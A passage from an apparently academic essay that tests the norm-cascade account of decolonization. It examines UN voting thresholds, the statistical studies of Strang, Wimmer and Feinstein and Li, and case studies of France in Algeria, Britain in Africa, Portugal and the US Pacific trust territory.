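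The stricter count includes only governments that had colonies to give up. Ten UN members still governed dependent territories in December 1960: Australia, Belgium, Britain, France, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Portugal, South Africa, Spain and the United States. To pass one-third, four of them had to accept independence as the general goal. Only the Netherlands and New Zealand voted for the Declaration that month. When the Assembly created a committee to apply it in November 1961, Britain, France, Spain and South Africa abstained, and at most two UN members can have missed the vote. At least four of the ten must therefore have voted yes, which puts the tipping point in late 1961.

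Counting the colonial powers' withdrawals gives yet another date. The United States left the Philippines and France left Syria in 1946, Britain left India in 1947, and the Netherlands recognized Indonesia in 1949. Four of the ten colonial powers had let at least one dependency go before 1950. But the Dutch had fought to keep Indonesia, and France was fighting in Indochina at the time, so this count is weak evidence of what either government thought proper.

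A rule that can put the tipping point in 1946, 1949, 1952 or 1961 is a weak test. The 1961 date is probably closest to what Finnemore and Sikkink mean, because the colonial powers were the critical states. But it fits the cascade explanation poorly, since the cascade was well under way by then and the two largest colonial powers were still abstaining. A defender could reply that Britain and France had accepted independence in practice and only disliked the wording of the resolutions. That may be true, but the evidence for it is that they were giving up their colonies, which is what the norm is supposed to explain.

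### New members and old ones

Counting votes is also circular, because decolonization created the new members. By the end of 1961, former dependencies held 35 of the 104 seats, just over a third, so they would have met the threshold even if every other government had opposed the norm. Only votes before that date can test the one-third rule.

This circularity made little difference to the 1960 vote. Former dependencies cast 31 of the 89 votes for the Declaration. Without them, 58 of the remaining 67 members would have voted for it, or 87 per cent instead of 90. Founding members held fifty seats in 1960, because Egypt and Syria then shared one, and cast 43 votes in favour. Between 31 and 40 founding members had voted for self-determination in 1952, so at least a few had since come to support it, even though the 1960 text was more demanding. Votes against also fell from fourteen in 1952 to none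 in 1960, which new members' votes cannot explain.

Some of the older governments did change their public position, but it is hard to tell from their votes whether they had been persuaded or wanted friends among the new members. Most of the Declaration's 43 sponsors were former dependencies, so the new states largely decided what the Assembly voted on. Older governments also had reason to seek their goodwill. The American mission in New York wanted to vote yes partly because of how an abstention would look in Africa and Asia, and other governments presumably reasoned the same way.

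### Measuring the norm

Goertz and Diehl (1992), in *Toward a Theory of International Norms*, used decolonization to develop guidelines for defining, measuring and testing norms, and discussed how norms relate to self-interest and power politics. Their approach is better than counting the governments that adopt a norm, because a government can vote against colonial rule out of self-interest, and a norm matters only if it influences governments beyond what self-interest explains.

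Even defining the norm is difficult. Goertz (1994), in *The norm of decolonization*, describes a norm that colonies have a right to self-determination "and eventually to political independence". A government that favoured independence in fifty years' time would count as an adopter under that wording, but as an opponent under the Declaration of 1960, which rejected lack of preparation as an excuse for delay. Many British ministers of the 1950s would be classified differently depending on which text the researcher used.

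Goertz also starts the story much earlier, around 1800, with the American and French revolutions. He says the norm developed during the nineteenth century, notably in Britain, for European settler colonies such as New Zealand and Australia. If he is right, the norm's spread after 1945 extended an existing rule to people it had left out. A count of adopters would then have to record whom each government thought the rule covered, as well as whether the government accepted it.

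Goertz considers the norm virtually uncontested by 1980 because writers by then treated the topic mainly as history. This fits internalization, the last stage in Finnemore and Sikkink's account. But people also stop arguing about colonies when hardly any are left, so the lack of debate in 1980 is weak evidence about what ended colonial rule in 1960.

### Event-history analysis and David Strang's colonies

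The statistical studies use event-history analysis, which medical researchers developed to study survival, and mostly avoid measuring opinion. The researcher lists the territories that could become independent and records, for each year, whether each one did. Nigeria would have a zero for 1958 and 1959 and a one for 1960, after which it drops out of the data. Each year's entry for a territory also includes facts from the previous year, such as whether there was a war or whether a neighbour had just become independent.

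The model then estimates how these facts change the yearly chance of independence, *p*. In the usual version it has the form

log [*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

where each *x* is one of the recorded facts and each *b* is its estimated effect. Raising *x* by one multiplies the odds by *e* to the power *b*. If *b* is 0.5, the odds rise by about 65 per cent. Independence is rare in any one year, so the chance itself rises by nearly the same proportion.

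Event-history models include the years in which a colony did not become independent. A historian who studies only successful independence movements may notice that many of them followed a war. A model that also includes the wars after which no colony became independent can test whether war made any difference. The model must also account for time, since the chance of independence was much higher in 1960 than in 1860 for every colony in the world. Much of the later dispute depends on how this is done.

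The sociologist David Strang applied the method to colonies in two studies, published in 1990 and 1991. The first covered 1870 to 1987. According to Wimmer and Feinstein's *The Rise of the Nation-State across the World, 1816 to 2001*, it found that colonies were more likely to become independent when one power dominated the world economy, when other colonies had recently left the same empire, and after the UN's anticolonial declaration of 1960. They were less likely to become independent if their ruler had a strong navy. The second study covered a longer period with fewer variables, and also found that the chance of independence rose with the number of colonies already independent anywhere in the world.

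Strang found that the rate at which colonies became independent varied with the historical period but hardly with a colony's age. If colonies had matured towards self-government at their own pace, as British and French officials liked to think, older colonies should have become independent at a higher rate than younger ones. The effect of the period suggests that something was probably affecting many colonies at once, which could have been a worldwide norm or a world war.

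Estimates of the 1960 Declaration's effect can also depend on the year from which a study counts it. The Assembly adopted the Declaration on 14 December, but all seventeen former dependencies that joined the UN that year had done so by early October. A variable that switches on in 1960 therefore credits the Declaration with the busiest year of decolonization, most of which came before it. A variable that switches on in 1961 avoids this problem. The same pressure may have produced both the new states and the Declaration, but that would not mean the Declaration sped up decolonization.

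### Wimmer and Feinstein's 145 territories

In 2010 Andreas Wimmer and Yuval Feinstein published a study of a much wider range of cases, following 145 territories from 1816 until each became a nation-state, or until 2001 if it never did. Their data include the land empires of the Habsburgs, Ottomans and Romanovs, the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, and countries that were never colonized, such as Japan and Switzerland. Wimmer and Feinstein count a territory as a nation-state once it has a written constitution that claims a nation of equal citizens as the basis of the state, and no foreign power controls its foreign policy. Dictatorships qualify if the dictator claims to rule in the name of the people.

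Wimmer and Feinstein tested several theories, including world polity theory, which is associated with the sociologist John Meyer. It holds that states take their form from models that are legitimate worldwide and are spread by international organizations. It overlaps with the norm-cascade model but differs from it, since a government might copy a constitution from abroad without having any view on colonial rule. They drew two predictions from the theory: a territory should be more likely to become a nation-state if it has more ties to international organizations, and if more of the world already consists of nation-states.

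Neither prediction held. Membership of intergovernmental organizations had no clear effect, and the worldwide number of nation-states had a negative effect, which they dismiss as meaningless for statistical reasons. They also found no support for three other popular explanations. Neither industrialization, measured by the length of railways, nor literacy had a reliable effect. More direct rule, measured by government spending, made a nation-state less likely, but a few rich Middle Eastern monarchies account for most of that result.

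Local and regional politics did matter. In Wimmer and Feinstein's main model, each nation-state created in the neighbourhood during the previous five years raised the odds of a territory becoming a nation-state by about 67 per cent, and each one created within the same empire by about 13 per cent. A war in the territory during the previous year raised the odds by about 62 per cent, and a war elsewhere in the empire by about 35 per cent. The existence of a national organization roughly tripled the odds. They conclude that nation-states appear when the balance of power shifts towards nationalists, because the old rulers are weaker, the nationalists have had longer to organize, or neighbours have shown that it can be done. They also suggest that the worldwide dominance of the nation-state could be a result of these separate successes and not their cause, a problem of circularity that also affects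 the Assembly votes.

Wimmer and Feinstein think the effect of neighbours is not simply a worldwide norm showing up locally, because neighbours already had an effect before 1915, when any worldwide pressure was much weaker. This is a reasonable argument for the nineteenth century, but the same statistical pattern could have had a different cause in 1960, when newly independent neighbours also had seats in the General Assembly.

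The study has three limitations as evidence about colonial rule. First, its outcome is broader than decolonization, since it puts Sweden's gradual reforms and Algeria's war of independence in the same category. Second, Wimmer and Feinstein give each colony the same number of memberships in international organizations as the state that ruled it, and they do not include the Assembly's votes. Third, they leave out most states smaller than 20,000 square kilometres, with exceptions such as the Gambia and Mauritius. This excludes most small islands, which are among the best places to look for independence without strong local pressure, as the norm-cascade model predicts.

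Wimmer and Feinstein also admit that their explanation fits two periods badly. The first is 1956 to 1965, when the odds were roughly twelve times those of 1816 to 1820 in their separate estimates by decade. The second starts in 1986 and includes the breakup of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. They note that Britain and France planned their withdrawal from sub-Saharan Africa in advance and "in the end supported, rather than fought" it. Their model, which is based on power, assumes that rulers who can keep a territory will try to, so it doesn't account for rulers who no longer want to. Wimmer and Feinstein ask whether these two waves were a matter of chance in the model's terms. They also consider the possibility that yearly data are too coarse to show how weak the rulers had become or how fast one territory copied another.

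### The dispute over the same data

Xue Li, a sociologist at Emory University, asked Wimmer and Feinstein for their data and reached the opposite conclusion. She and her supervisor, Alexander Hicks, published a re-analysis in the *American Sociological Review* in 2016. A chapter of Li's 2015 doctoral dissertation, *Globalization, Nation-State, and International Organizations*, gives the fullest account of what seems to be the same work.

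Her main objection is that Wimmer and Feinstein looked for a worldwide model of the nation-state in a century when it did not yet dominate. Until 1945 it competed with empires that many people considered legitimate. An effect that existed only after 1945 would be hard to see in an average over nearly two hundred years. She therefore split the data at 1945, when the Second World War ended and the UN began.

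| | Wimmer and Feinstein, 1816–2001 | Li, 1816–1945 | Li, 1946–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly observations | 16,488 to 17,522 | 14,042 | 2,442 |
| Nation-states in the world | Negative, but not meaningful | No clear effect | Raises the odds |
| Ruler's memberships in intergovernmental organizations | No clear effect | No clear effect | Raises the odds |
| New nation-states among neighbours | Raises the odds | No clear effect | Raises the odds |
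| New nation-states in the same empire | Raises the odds | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Wars elsewhere in the empire | Raises the odds | Raises the odds | Lowers the odds |
| Wars in the territory | Raises the odds | Raises the odds | No clear effect |

After 1945, an increase of ten in the number of nation-states worldwide was associated with about 50 per cent higher odds that a given territory would become one. The odd result for wars in the empire comes from the years 1946 to 1949 and disappears when Li treats those years separately. She also added data, available from 1953, on international non-governmental organizations such as human rights and women's groups. She found that a territory with more of these organizations was more likely to become a nation-state.

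Li found that between 1950 and 2001, growth in the worldwide number of nation-states raised the odds that a dependency would become one, but had no clear effect on countries that already ruled themselves. For dependencies, ten more nation-states went with odds about two and a half times as high. This is roughly the pattern one would expect from a norm against colonial rule, rather than from a trend that affected every country equally. The comparison is weak, however, because few self-ruling countries were not yet nation-states by that time, and several of those were Gulf monarchies. The pattern could also reflect a steady weakening of the colonial powers, which would have affected dependencies but not the monarchies.

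The two teams also measure time differently. Wimmer and Feinstein's published tables use a smooth curve through the calendar years, which absorbs anything that rises or falls gradually over the period. The worldwide number of nation-states also rises gradually, so it nearly duplicates the curve and the model cannot separate their effects. That is why they call their negative result meaningless. Their finding is also weaker than it sounds, because a model that could not have detected a worldwide effect is poor evidence that there was none.

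Li's curve for the split periods instead follows the time since the last event. If this leaves more of the calendar trend unexplained, the estimated effect of the number of nation-states can include that trend, along with the effects of anything else that was changing in the same years. Her method could therefore attribute the effects of Britain and France's decline to the norm, just as Wimmer and Feinstein's could attribute the norm's effects to the calendar trend. Other studies can face the same problem. *Back to the Future* (Carter and Signorino 2010), a study of how to model time in data of this kind, used simulations to test how such curves perform when another variable has a time trend.

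Another weakness of Li's worldwide variable, the number of nation-states in the world, is that it is the same for every territory in a given year, so her 2,442 observations after 1945 contain only 56 different values of it. Most of the new states appeared in two bursts, around 1960 and around 1991. Wimmer and Feinstein had already found a similar problem in Strang's work, where the worldwide effect disappears when the years after 1955, which include most of African decolonization, are excluded. The statistical evidence for a worldwide effect may therefore depend on a couple of episodes.

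The figures on non-governmental organizations are weaker still. The yearbook that supplied them did not appear every year until 1983, so Li estimated the missing years by drawing straight lines between the years she had. The figures are also so closely correlated with the number of nation-states (0.96) that she could not put both in the same model. An apparent effect of either one may therefore be an effect of the other, or of the passing of time.

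Wimmer and Feinstein replied in the same issue of the journal as Li and Hicks's article, and they kept their earlier view in *Still No Robust Evidence for World Polity Theory* (2016). In 2010 they had relied only on results that held up under three different ways of representing time, while Li's main tables for the period after 1945 use one. By that standard, her finding is plausible but needs more checks. However, she is right to object to averaging over two centuries, because testing a norm in the years before most governments held it will make it look weaker than it was.

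Effects from neighbouring territories are the best-supported finding in the exchange, since they appear in Wimmer and Feinstein's full period and in Li's results after 1945. The evidence for a worldwide effect depends on where researchers divide the period and how they model time. Neither team measured disapproval of colonial rule directly, so the argument is about whether a growing number of nation-states is a good proxy for it.

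### A count of states since 1820

In *The Long Run Trend in Sovereign State Proliferation*, Papanikos (2026) counts the world's sovereign states once a decade from 1820, when there were 36, to 2020, when there were 195. The working paper has had only an initial peer review, and Papanikos heads the Athens Institute, which published it.

In Papanikos's simplest model, the number of states grows by about 3 per cent a decade before 1960 and about 8 per cent afterwards. When he adds an index of human development that combines income per person, literacy and human rights, the general upward trend disappears, but about three-quarters of the extra growth after 1960 remains. He takes this to mean that development explains the general trend, and he attributes the remaining extra growth to decolonization and changing international norms.

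The paper has only twenty-one observations, seven of them from 1960 onwards, so it can support little more than a description. Development, literacy and the number of states all rose over these two centuries, and almost anything else that rose would fit nearly as well. Papanikos acknowledges that independence may itself promote development and that the results are associations, not proof of cause. The variable for the years after 1960 also covers the breakup of the Soviet Union, which had little to do with the UN's campaign against overseas colonies. The way this variable is built makes the predicted number of states nearly double at once in 1960, before the faster growth begins, so the "acceleration" is partly a jump. The finding that decolonization increased the number of states is also true almost by definition. The paper does confirm what historians already accepted, that something unusual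 happened around 1960 that slow social change does not explain.

### Why the models cannot separate the causes

If the norm against colonial rule sped up independence, it would have done so mainly in the late 1950s and early 1960s. In the same years France was fighting in Algeria, Britain had just fought rebellions in Kenya and Malaya, and each colony that became independent set an example for its neighbours. The norm, the wars and the neighbours' examples all raise the predicted chance of independence for the same territories at the same time. A statistical model can separate their effects only by using cases where some were present and others absent, such as a colony with no newly independent neighbours or one whose ruler was at peace, and there are few such cases around 1960.

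The causes also influenced each other. Wimmer and Feinstein suggest that the wars in Algeria and Cameroon made France less able and less willing to hold back its West African colonies. But criticism at the UN may have added to the damage the Algerian war did to France, and in the model this would appear as an effect of war. Similarly, if Ghana's independence encouraged Nigeria, it may have done so by example or because Ghana's delegates could now attack colonial rule at the UN. Both would appear as an effect of neighbours. War can also spread ideas itself. In *Wisdom Is Welcome Wherever It Comes From*, a study of how states formed in Scandinavia, Grynaviski and Steinsson argue that war brings societies into contact and so helps them copy each other's institutions.

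Wimmer's later work tries to trace these routes in more detail. Wimmer (2021) proposes that ideas spread through many overlapping networks rather than from a single world culture. *Diffusion Through Multiple Domains* (Wimmer, Lee and LaViolette 2025) follows cultural nationalism through 2,300 European cities between 1770 and 1930. Similarly detailed data on colonies might show whether people in Lagos were responding to events in Accra, London or New York.

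A better test of the norm itself would replace the worldwide total with the pressure on each colonial power in each year, such as the number of Assembly votes that criticized it by name. Portugal and Britain faced very different amounts of criticism in 1965, so this measure would not depend only on the year. It would still be flawed, because Portugal drew the most criticism for the very reason that it refused to leave its colonies. A simple model might therefore make UN pressure appear to prevent independence.

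The British and French withdrawal from Africa is still the hardest part to explain by power alone. Wimmer and Feinstein measure a ruling state's armies, steel production and wars, but not its willingness to use its power. Either a norm or a new estimate of what the colonies were worth could have changed that willingness. The two would look identical in yearly data, but ministers and officials deciding whether to stay may have written down which one they had in mind.

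## Case studies of colonial governments under UN pressure

France, Britain, Portugal and the United States all faced criticism at the UN around 1960 but reacted very differently. France fought rebels in Algeria for nearly eight years before it left. Britain gave up most of its African colonies in about a decade, usually without a war. Portugal fought in three colonies until its army overthrew the government in 1974. The United States never had to fight for its Pacific trust territory after 1945, and kept control of it until at least 1986. Historians can sometimes learn the reasons for these differences from official papers, where they have access to them.

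These governments were not equally exposed to outside judgement. Britain had to answer for dozens of colonies in a General Assembly where it had one vote. France said that Algeria was part of France and at times refused to attend the debates. Portugal said much the same about Angola and Mozambique, but it had no veto in the Security Council and relied on allies that had one. People in the Pacific islands that the United States held in trust could petition the UN, which also sent visiting missions, but final authority over the islands lay with the Security Council, where the United States had a veto.

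### Algeria

The Algerian National Liberation Front (FLN) began its revolt in November 1954, when about a million European settlers lived in Algeria. France told the UN that the fighting was a domestic matter, but in 1955 the General Assembly voted 28 to 27 to put the Algerian question on its agenda, and the French delegation walked out.

Saeed (2021), in *Decolonization Struggles at the United Nations*, studies the debates from then until 1961. She identifies an anticolonial, internationalist position and an opposing one centred on France and its civilizing role. Both sides appealed to human rights and development but meant different things by them. In her account, the anticolonial position won as more states rallied to the Algerian cause.

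The votes support her claim about the Assembly. In December 1958 a resolution recognizing the Algerians' right to independence fell one vote short of a two-thirds majority, with 35 in favour and 18 against. Two years later a similar one passed by 63 to 8. Seventeen states had joined the UN in between, so at least eleven of the extra votes came from governments that were already members in 1958. But a change of opinion in the Assembly did not necessarily change French policy, and by December 1960 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, had already offered Algeria self-determination.

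Matthew Connelly's *A Diplomatic Revolution* (2002) puts the rebels' diplomacy at the centre of the Algerian war. It argues that the FLN pursued self-rule internationally from the start, whereas historians had usually described the war as a domestic French crisis. Teniou's *The Algerian Revolution in the United Nations* (2020) similarly treats diplomacy as an extension of the armed struggle. Clancy-Smith's *The End of Empire and the Transnational System* (2012), a review of Connelly's book, credits the war with creating today's transnational system, which is a large claim to make about one conflict.

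Diplomacy was a sensible strategy for the Algerian guerrillas because their army was weaker than the French. In 1959 the American magazine Time reported that they were ill-equipped, faced half a million French troops, and relied on anticolonialism as a "moral weapon". *Rethinking Decolonization* (Thomas and Thompson, 2018) treats this as part of a general pattern in which movements that could not end an empire by force attacked its moral standing instead.

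The rebels did not expect much from the UN. An Algerian account of the debates, translated by the Wilson Center Digital Archive, dismisses one favourable resolution as a pious wish because the UN had no means under it to impose anything on France. The rebels also wanted more than moral support. Connelly's article *Rethinking the Cold War and Decolonization* says that Khrushchev embraced their foreign minister, Belkacem Krim, during his 1960 visit to the UN and promised all possible aid. Ferhat Abbas, who had drafted the 1943 manifesto and now led the provisional government, was in Beijing that autumn. The UN gave the rebels both an audience and access to a superpower, and these two kinds of help are hard to separate.

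De Gaulle made his offer on 16 September 1959, just before the Assembly's annual session. Algerians could choose independence, integration with France, or home rule in association with it. In the Algerian account, his only purpose was to please the UN. If so, this would be excellent evidence for the norm-cascade explanation, but the rebels had a strong motive to call the offer insincere. The offer hurt them abroad, and *Time* thought it put them at a "moral disadvantage" for the first time. Boulevard Extérieur's *Il y a cinquante ans aux Nations Unies* recounts how the Saudi delegate called de Gaulle's plan a fraud and complained that others had rushed to welcome it.

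The timing suggests that de Gaulle cared how the Assembly would receive his offer, but it does not show whether he had already decided to leave Algeria. *De Gaulle et l'Algérie* (Durez 2021) describes his intentions on returning to power in 1958 as still a mystery. He may have accepted the principle of self-determination to keep as much of Algeria as he could, hoping that Algerians would choose association.

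The Algerian war put more pressure on France than the UN did. A revolt by settlers and army officers had brought down the Fourth Republic in May 1958 and returned de Gaulle to office. By late 1959 the French army had the upper hand in the fighting, but holding Algeria took half a million men, and some of the army's officers attempted a coup in April 1961. The settlement of 1962 let France keep military bases and conduct atomic tests in Algeria for a time. De Gaulle gave up French rule but kept some of what the armed forces valued most, as one would expect from a government weighing losses against gains.

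In *Ending Empire* (2005), Hendrik Spruyt attributes the delay to domestic politics. He argues that a government finds it harder to give up territory when there are many veto players, meaning parties, officials or officers able to block a change. The Fourth Republic's weak coalitions depended on parties that could bring them down over Algeria, while the 1958 constitution gave the president much more freedom. France changed its policy sixteen months after the change of regime, whereas UN criticism had been going on for four years. Spruyt's account therefore explains the timing better than the norm does. It explains who could stop a withdrawal, but not why de Gaulle came to want one, or at least to risk it.

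### Equality and federation in French West Africa

*Out of Empire* (Cooper 2013) describes how many leaders in France's colonies south of the Sahara sought equality with France rather than separate states. In 1946 African deputies in Paris forced the French parliament to extend citizenship to everyone in the overseas territories. Trade unions then used that citizenship to demand the same pay and benefits as workers in France. A railway strike in 1947–48 lasted up to five months, and a general strike helped push through a labour code with a forty-hour week and paid holidays. Léopold Sédar Senghor, later the first president of Senegal, wanted the West African territories to form a federation that would join France as an equal in a larger confederation.

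The cost alarmed French officials. In 1956 a minister complained that citizenship had come to mean "equality in standard of living". The government responded with a law that gave each territory an elected government and its own budget. From then on, a teacher or railwayman who wanted higher pay had to ask a local government funded by local taxpayers. Senghor called this "balkanization". Félix Houphouët-Boigny of Côte d'Ivoire opposed an African federation, and other leaders did not want to share their new powers. Senegal and the French Soudan (now Mali) did federate, but their union soon broke up. By the end of 1960 French West Africa consisted of small states that, according to Cooper, no major leader had wanted in 1945.

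Cooper (2025), in *Decolonizing Decolonization*, adds that France for a time wanted to bring its African territories into the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union. France's partners refused to share the burden. French and African leaders then "backed into" independence for each territory, which neither had sought until the late 1950s.

Cooper's evidence complicates the norm-cascade model's prediction that colonies should increasingly become independent without strong local pressure. There was a lot of local pressure in much of French West Africa, but its aim was equality within the empire. A researcher who looks only for independence movements will miss it and may credit the norm of self-determination. The evidence supports the cost explanation, although the costs came from a moral claim. France had declared Africans to be citizens and could not easily justify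 paying a citizen in Dakar less than one in Marseille. Independence was partly a way for France to escape this norm of equal citizenship.

Self-determination may explain why colonies became separate states better than it explains when they did. Cooper points out that a new state could take a seat in the Assembly and exchange ambassadors, whereas a federation of former colonies with France had no established place in that system. Steinmetz (2025), in *Explaining geopolitical inventiveness*, instead counts the UN among four conditions that gave leaders room to experiment with federations and unions, along with late colonial reforms, the hurried transfer of power and the Cold War. Both could be right. Leaders could promote a federation at the UN, but the seats went to separate states, and a politician who gave up sovereignty to a larger union would lose his country's vote.

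### Britain around 1960

In 1957 Macmillan commissioned a study of the balance of advantage "of losing or keeping each particular territory". It concluded, as quoted by Cooper, that giving independence too early could do damage, but that holding back a territory that was ready, for Britain's "own selfish interests", would be far more dangerous economically than a friendly parting. Officials hoped that former colonies would stay in the Commonwealth and keep using sterling. They worried about Britain's reputation mainly among the people who would soon run those countries.

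British officials were much less concerned to please the UN. The historian Wm. Roger Louis, who worked from the British archives, describes officials who by the late 1950s saw it as something like Frankenstein's monster. Macmillan's letter to Eisenhower about the 1960 Declaration expresses similar resentment. This resentment is ambiguous evidence of the UN's influence. It suggests that the criticism had some effect, but a government can dislike being criticized without changing its policy.

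In his best-known speech on Africa, Macmillan told the white parliament in Cape Town on 3 February 1960 that a "wind of change" was blowing through the continent. According to a Cabinet Office record of his tour, published in Politicsweb's *What MacMillan told Verwoerd (and vice versa)*, the text would have surprised nobody in Britain. One of its most effective passages was a quotation from a speech that the foreign secretary had given at the UN five months earlier. Having to speak in the Assembly had evidently pushed ministers to state a position on race that they could then repeat elsewhere. The historian Susan Williams warns against reading Macmillan's speech as simple support for African independence. She concludes from newly released documents that he wanted Britain to shape the direction of change.

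The dates suggest that fear of violence was the more immediate cause. In January 1959 ministers and East African governors were thinking of independence in about 1970 for Tanganyika and 1975 for Kenya. The two countries became independent in 1961 and 1963. In March 1959 guards at the Hola camp in Kenya beat eleven detainees to death, and the government of Nyasaland (now Malawi) declared an emergency and arrested hundreds of people. Iain Macleod became colonial secretary that October and deliberately sped up the move to independence. He later said that any other policy would have led to terrible bloodshed. Britain had therefore set the new pace before the Assembly adopted its Declaration in December 1960.

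By 1962 British ministers no longer felt in control. Cooper quotes a report to the Cabinet that officials throughout Kenya thought the advance to independence was too fast, but "could think of no way in which it could now be slowed down". Delay risked "provoking a violent African reaction". Britain had put down the Mau Mau rebellion only a few years earlier, with great loss of life, and did not want to do it again. The passages Cooper quotes are about disorder rather than UN censure, though the prospect of censure could have been another reason to avoid a second war in Kenya.

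Tesser, in *Rethinking the End of Empire*, thinks scholars have exaggerated popular nationalism in such cases. In her account, self-interested local elites wanted more power, often within the empire, and great powers with little knowledge of local politics mistook all sorts of unrest for a demand for nationhood. The powers usually responded by recognizing new autonomous territories or states, where they could keep influence through the elites they had recognized. Some of the British evidence fits her account well. Officials searched for "moderate" leaders in Kenya, and came to admire how firmly Nkrumah dealt with the trade unions that had helped him to power.

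The norm could explain a change that Tesser's argument does not. She includes autonomy among the things that great powers granted, and in the nineteenth century they often granted nothing more. By 1960 a British government that wanted to satisfy a local elite had to offer a sovereign state within a few years. Self-interest alone doesn't explain why Britain had to offer more, though the example of neighbouring colonies might. Spruyt's account helps explain the exceptions. Macmillan's cabinet could withdraw where few Europeans had settled, but the white settlers of Southern Rhodesia ran their own government and army, and in 1965 they declared independence to avoid majority rule.

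### Portugal

Portugal is the hardest of these cases to explain by a norm cascade. The dictator António Salazar renamed the colonies "overseas provinces" in 1951, four years before Portugal joined the UN. Revolts began in Angola in 1961, Portuguese Guinea in 1963 and Mozambique in 1964. The General Assembly condemned Portugal almost every year. In 1963 the Security Council asked states to stop supplying it with arms for use in Africa, but Portugal kept fighting until 1974.

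Portugal could resist UN pressure partly because its allies protected it. In March 1961 the United States voted with the Soviet Union for an inquiry into Angola, which shocked the government in Lisbon. But the American lease on an air base in Portugal's Azores islands was due to expire at the end of 1962, and American pressure soon eased. Britain, France and the United States all abstained on the arms resolution of 1963. They would not defend Portuguese rule in public or force an ally to give it up. States that were critical in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense had accepted the norm for themselves but were unwilling to sacrifice much to enforce it on others.

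Portugal's political system also made censure less effective, because citizens had little chance to punish the government for its poor reputation abroad. Salazar censored the press, allowed no free elections, and used foreign criticism to present the country as standing "proudly alone". The regime did make some concessions to its critics' language. In 1961 it abolished the legal status that had denied Portuguese citizenship to most Africans in its mainland colonies. It also insisted that it ran a multiracial nation, as one would expect of a government that knew it could not openly defend racial rule. Consistent with the fourth prediction, Portugal justified itself in the norm's terms while it resisted, but the justification did not lead to retreat.

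Another explanation, from Cooper, is that the parts of an empire that were changing were the most vulnerable, so colonial rule collapsed first where Britain and France had tried to make it more participatory. Portugal had not tried this, so a docker in Luanda could not use a vote or a legal trade union to demand what workers in Lisbon had, and those workers had few rights themselves. Cooper gives this explanation only a sentence, and his later article counts Portugal among the powers that tried to save colonial rule through development. The difference must therefore lie in political rights rather than in spending. His explanation fits the order of events, but it would need testing on other closed regimes.

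The colonial wars in Africa ended Portuguese rule there. By the early 1970s they were taking roughly two-fifths of the state budget, and young men were emigrating to avoid service. In February 1974 General António de Spínola, a former commander in Guinea, published a book saying that Portugal could not win by military means. Junior officers who had spent years fighting in Africa overthrew the regime on 25 April. Their coup made it possible for the new government to recognize the colonies' right to independence in July, and there is little sign that UN resolutions influenced the officers.

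The norm probably helped prolong the wars. Independent neighbours such as Tanzania and Zambia gave the guerrillas bases, and African governments regarded such support as a duty. In November 1973 the Assembly welcomed the independence of Guinea-Bissau while Portuguese troops still held its main towns. But many of the guerrillas' weapons came from the Soviet bloc, which had other reasons for supplying them.

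### The American islands in the Pacific

The Trust Territory of the Pacific Islands, or Micronesia, consisted of more than two thousand islands that the United States had taken from Japan. In 1945 the War Department wanted the United States to own them outright. "They are not colonies; they are outposts," wrote the secretary of war, Henry Stimson. The State Department preferred UN trusteeship because the trend was against colonies. The departments compromised on a "strategic" trust, which the United States could fortify and which nobody could end without its consent.

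In *Linking Colonization and Decolonization*, Gaffaney (1995) asks whether the United States loosened its control in the 1960s simply because its reasons for taking the islands no longer applied. He starts with political scientist David Lake's model, in which a state chooses empire when a territory adds to its security, costs little to govern and might otherwise turn against it. Long-range missiles had made the islands less valuable as a forward defence, and the cost of running them was rising, so an American withdrawal to save money would fit Lake's model.

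But the United States spent much more. Adjusted for inflation, its appropriations for the territory rose from about $24 million in 1962 to $56 million in 1963, and reached $126 million in 1970. According to Gaffaney, it did so to keep the islands with their inhabitants' consent. In a confidential memorandum of April 1962, President Kennedy referred to a change in "the attitude of the rest of the world" towards the remaining dependent areas, and concluded that the islands needed faster development and should move into a lasting relationship with the United States. An economic mission under Anthony Solomon, a Harvard professor, then recommended holding a plebiscite in 1968. It expected heavy spending before the vote to create a "sense of progress" and persuade the islanders to stay.

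Kennedy's memorandum is perhaps the clearest private evidence in any of these cases that outside opinion affected policy. Gaffaney weakens his argument about timing by misdating the Declaration to December 1961, which makes the memorandum seem to follow it by five months rather than sixteen. However, a UN mission had visited the islands in 1961, and the Trusteeship Council had urged "realistic target dates" for their advance. Criticism grew sharper afterwards. Bolivia's delegate called the islands a "shoestring empire", and in 1966 the Soviet Union sought, without success, a deadline for a vote on self-determination.

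Local politicians also pressed for self-government. American schools had given young people from scattered islands a common language, and the administration hired them as officials. They formed the Congress of Micronesia in 1965, and in 1969 its status commission called for self-government in free association with the United States. The US government agreed to negotiate, and in 1970 it offered a commonwealth modeled on Puerto Rico, which was less than the commission wanted. Some Peace Corps volunteers encouraged demands for autonomy, and after officials complained, the government cut the number of volunteers from 665 to 411 in a year.

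The islanders had limited room to refuse, because by 1970 they imported about five times as much as they exported and American money paid for the difference. This is close to what Tesser describes, since the United States had created the elite it negotiated with and kept that elite dependent. But the norm seems to have made the Americans seek consent, and the Micronesian elite used this to get better terms, though the United States kept the military rights it cared about most. The Northern Marianas chose to become an American commonwealth, while the other islands became three self-governing states in free association with the United States, which was responsible for their defence.

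### The four predictions

The table applies the model's four predictions to each ruling government. It leaves out French West Africa, where France faced less direct criticism at the UN than over Algeria.

| Case | Wide support for the norm came first | Rule ended without strong local pressure | Private papers show worry about censure | Resistance weakened while material position held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
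| France in Algeria | Yes | No, after a long war | Probable, from the timing of the 1959 offer | Partly, since France was ahead in the field but paying heavily |
| Britain in Africa | Yes, but the faster timetable came before the 1960 Declaration | In some colonies | Yes, though fear of violence is more prominent | Partly |
| Portugal | Yes, by more than a decade | No, after three wars | No clear evidence | No, the army overthrew the government |
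| United States in Micronesia | Yes | Yes, the pressure was peaceful | Yes, in the 1962 memorandum | Partly, with military rights kept |

The United States best fits the idea that UN pressure influenced colonial governments, but it gave up the least. Its territory was small and poor, and winning consent there cost little relative to the US budget. France and Britain had more to lose and gave way when violence, or the fear of it, had made staying harder. Portugal had lost the argument at the UN by 1960 but stayed until its officers refused to keep fighting. Censure seems to have influenced these governments most where they had little to lose by yielding, and to have affected how they left more than whether they did.

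### What officials' reasons can prove

Case studies can correct what a statistical model gets wrong about motives and the order of events. None of the models measures the cost of equal citizenship, which Cooper found that French officials were trying to avoid. Tanganyika became independent a year after the 1960 Declaration, but Macleod had changed the timetable for independence before the Declaration existed.

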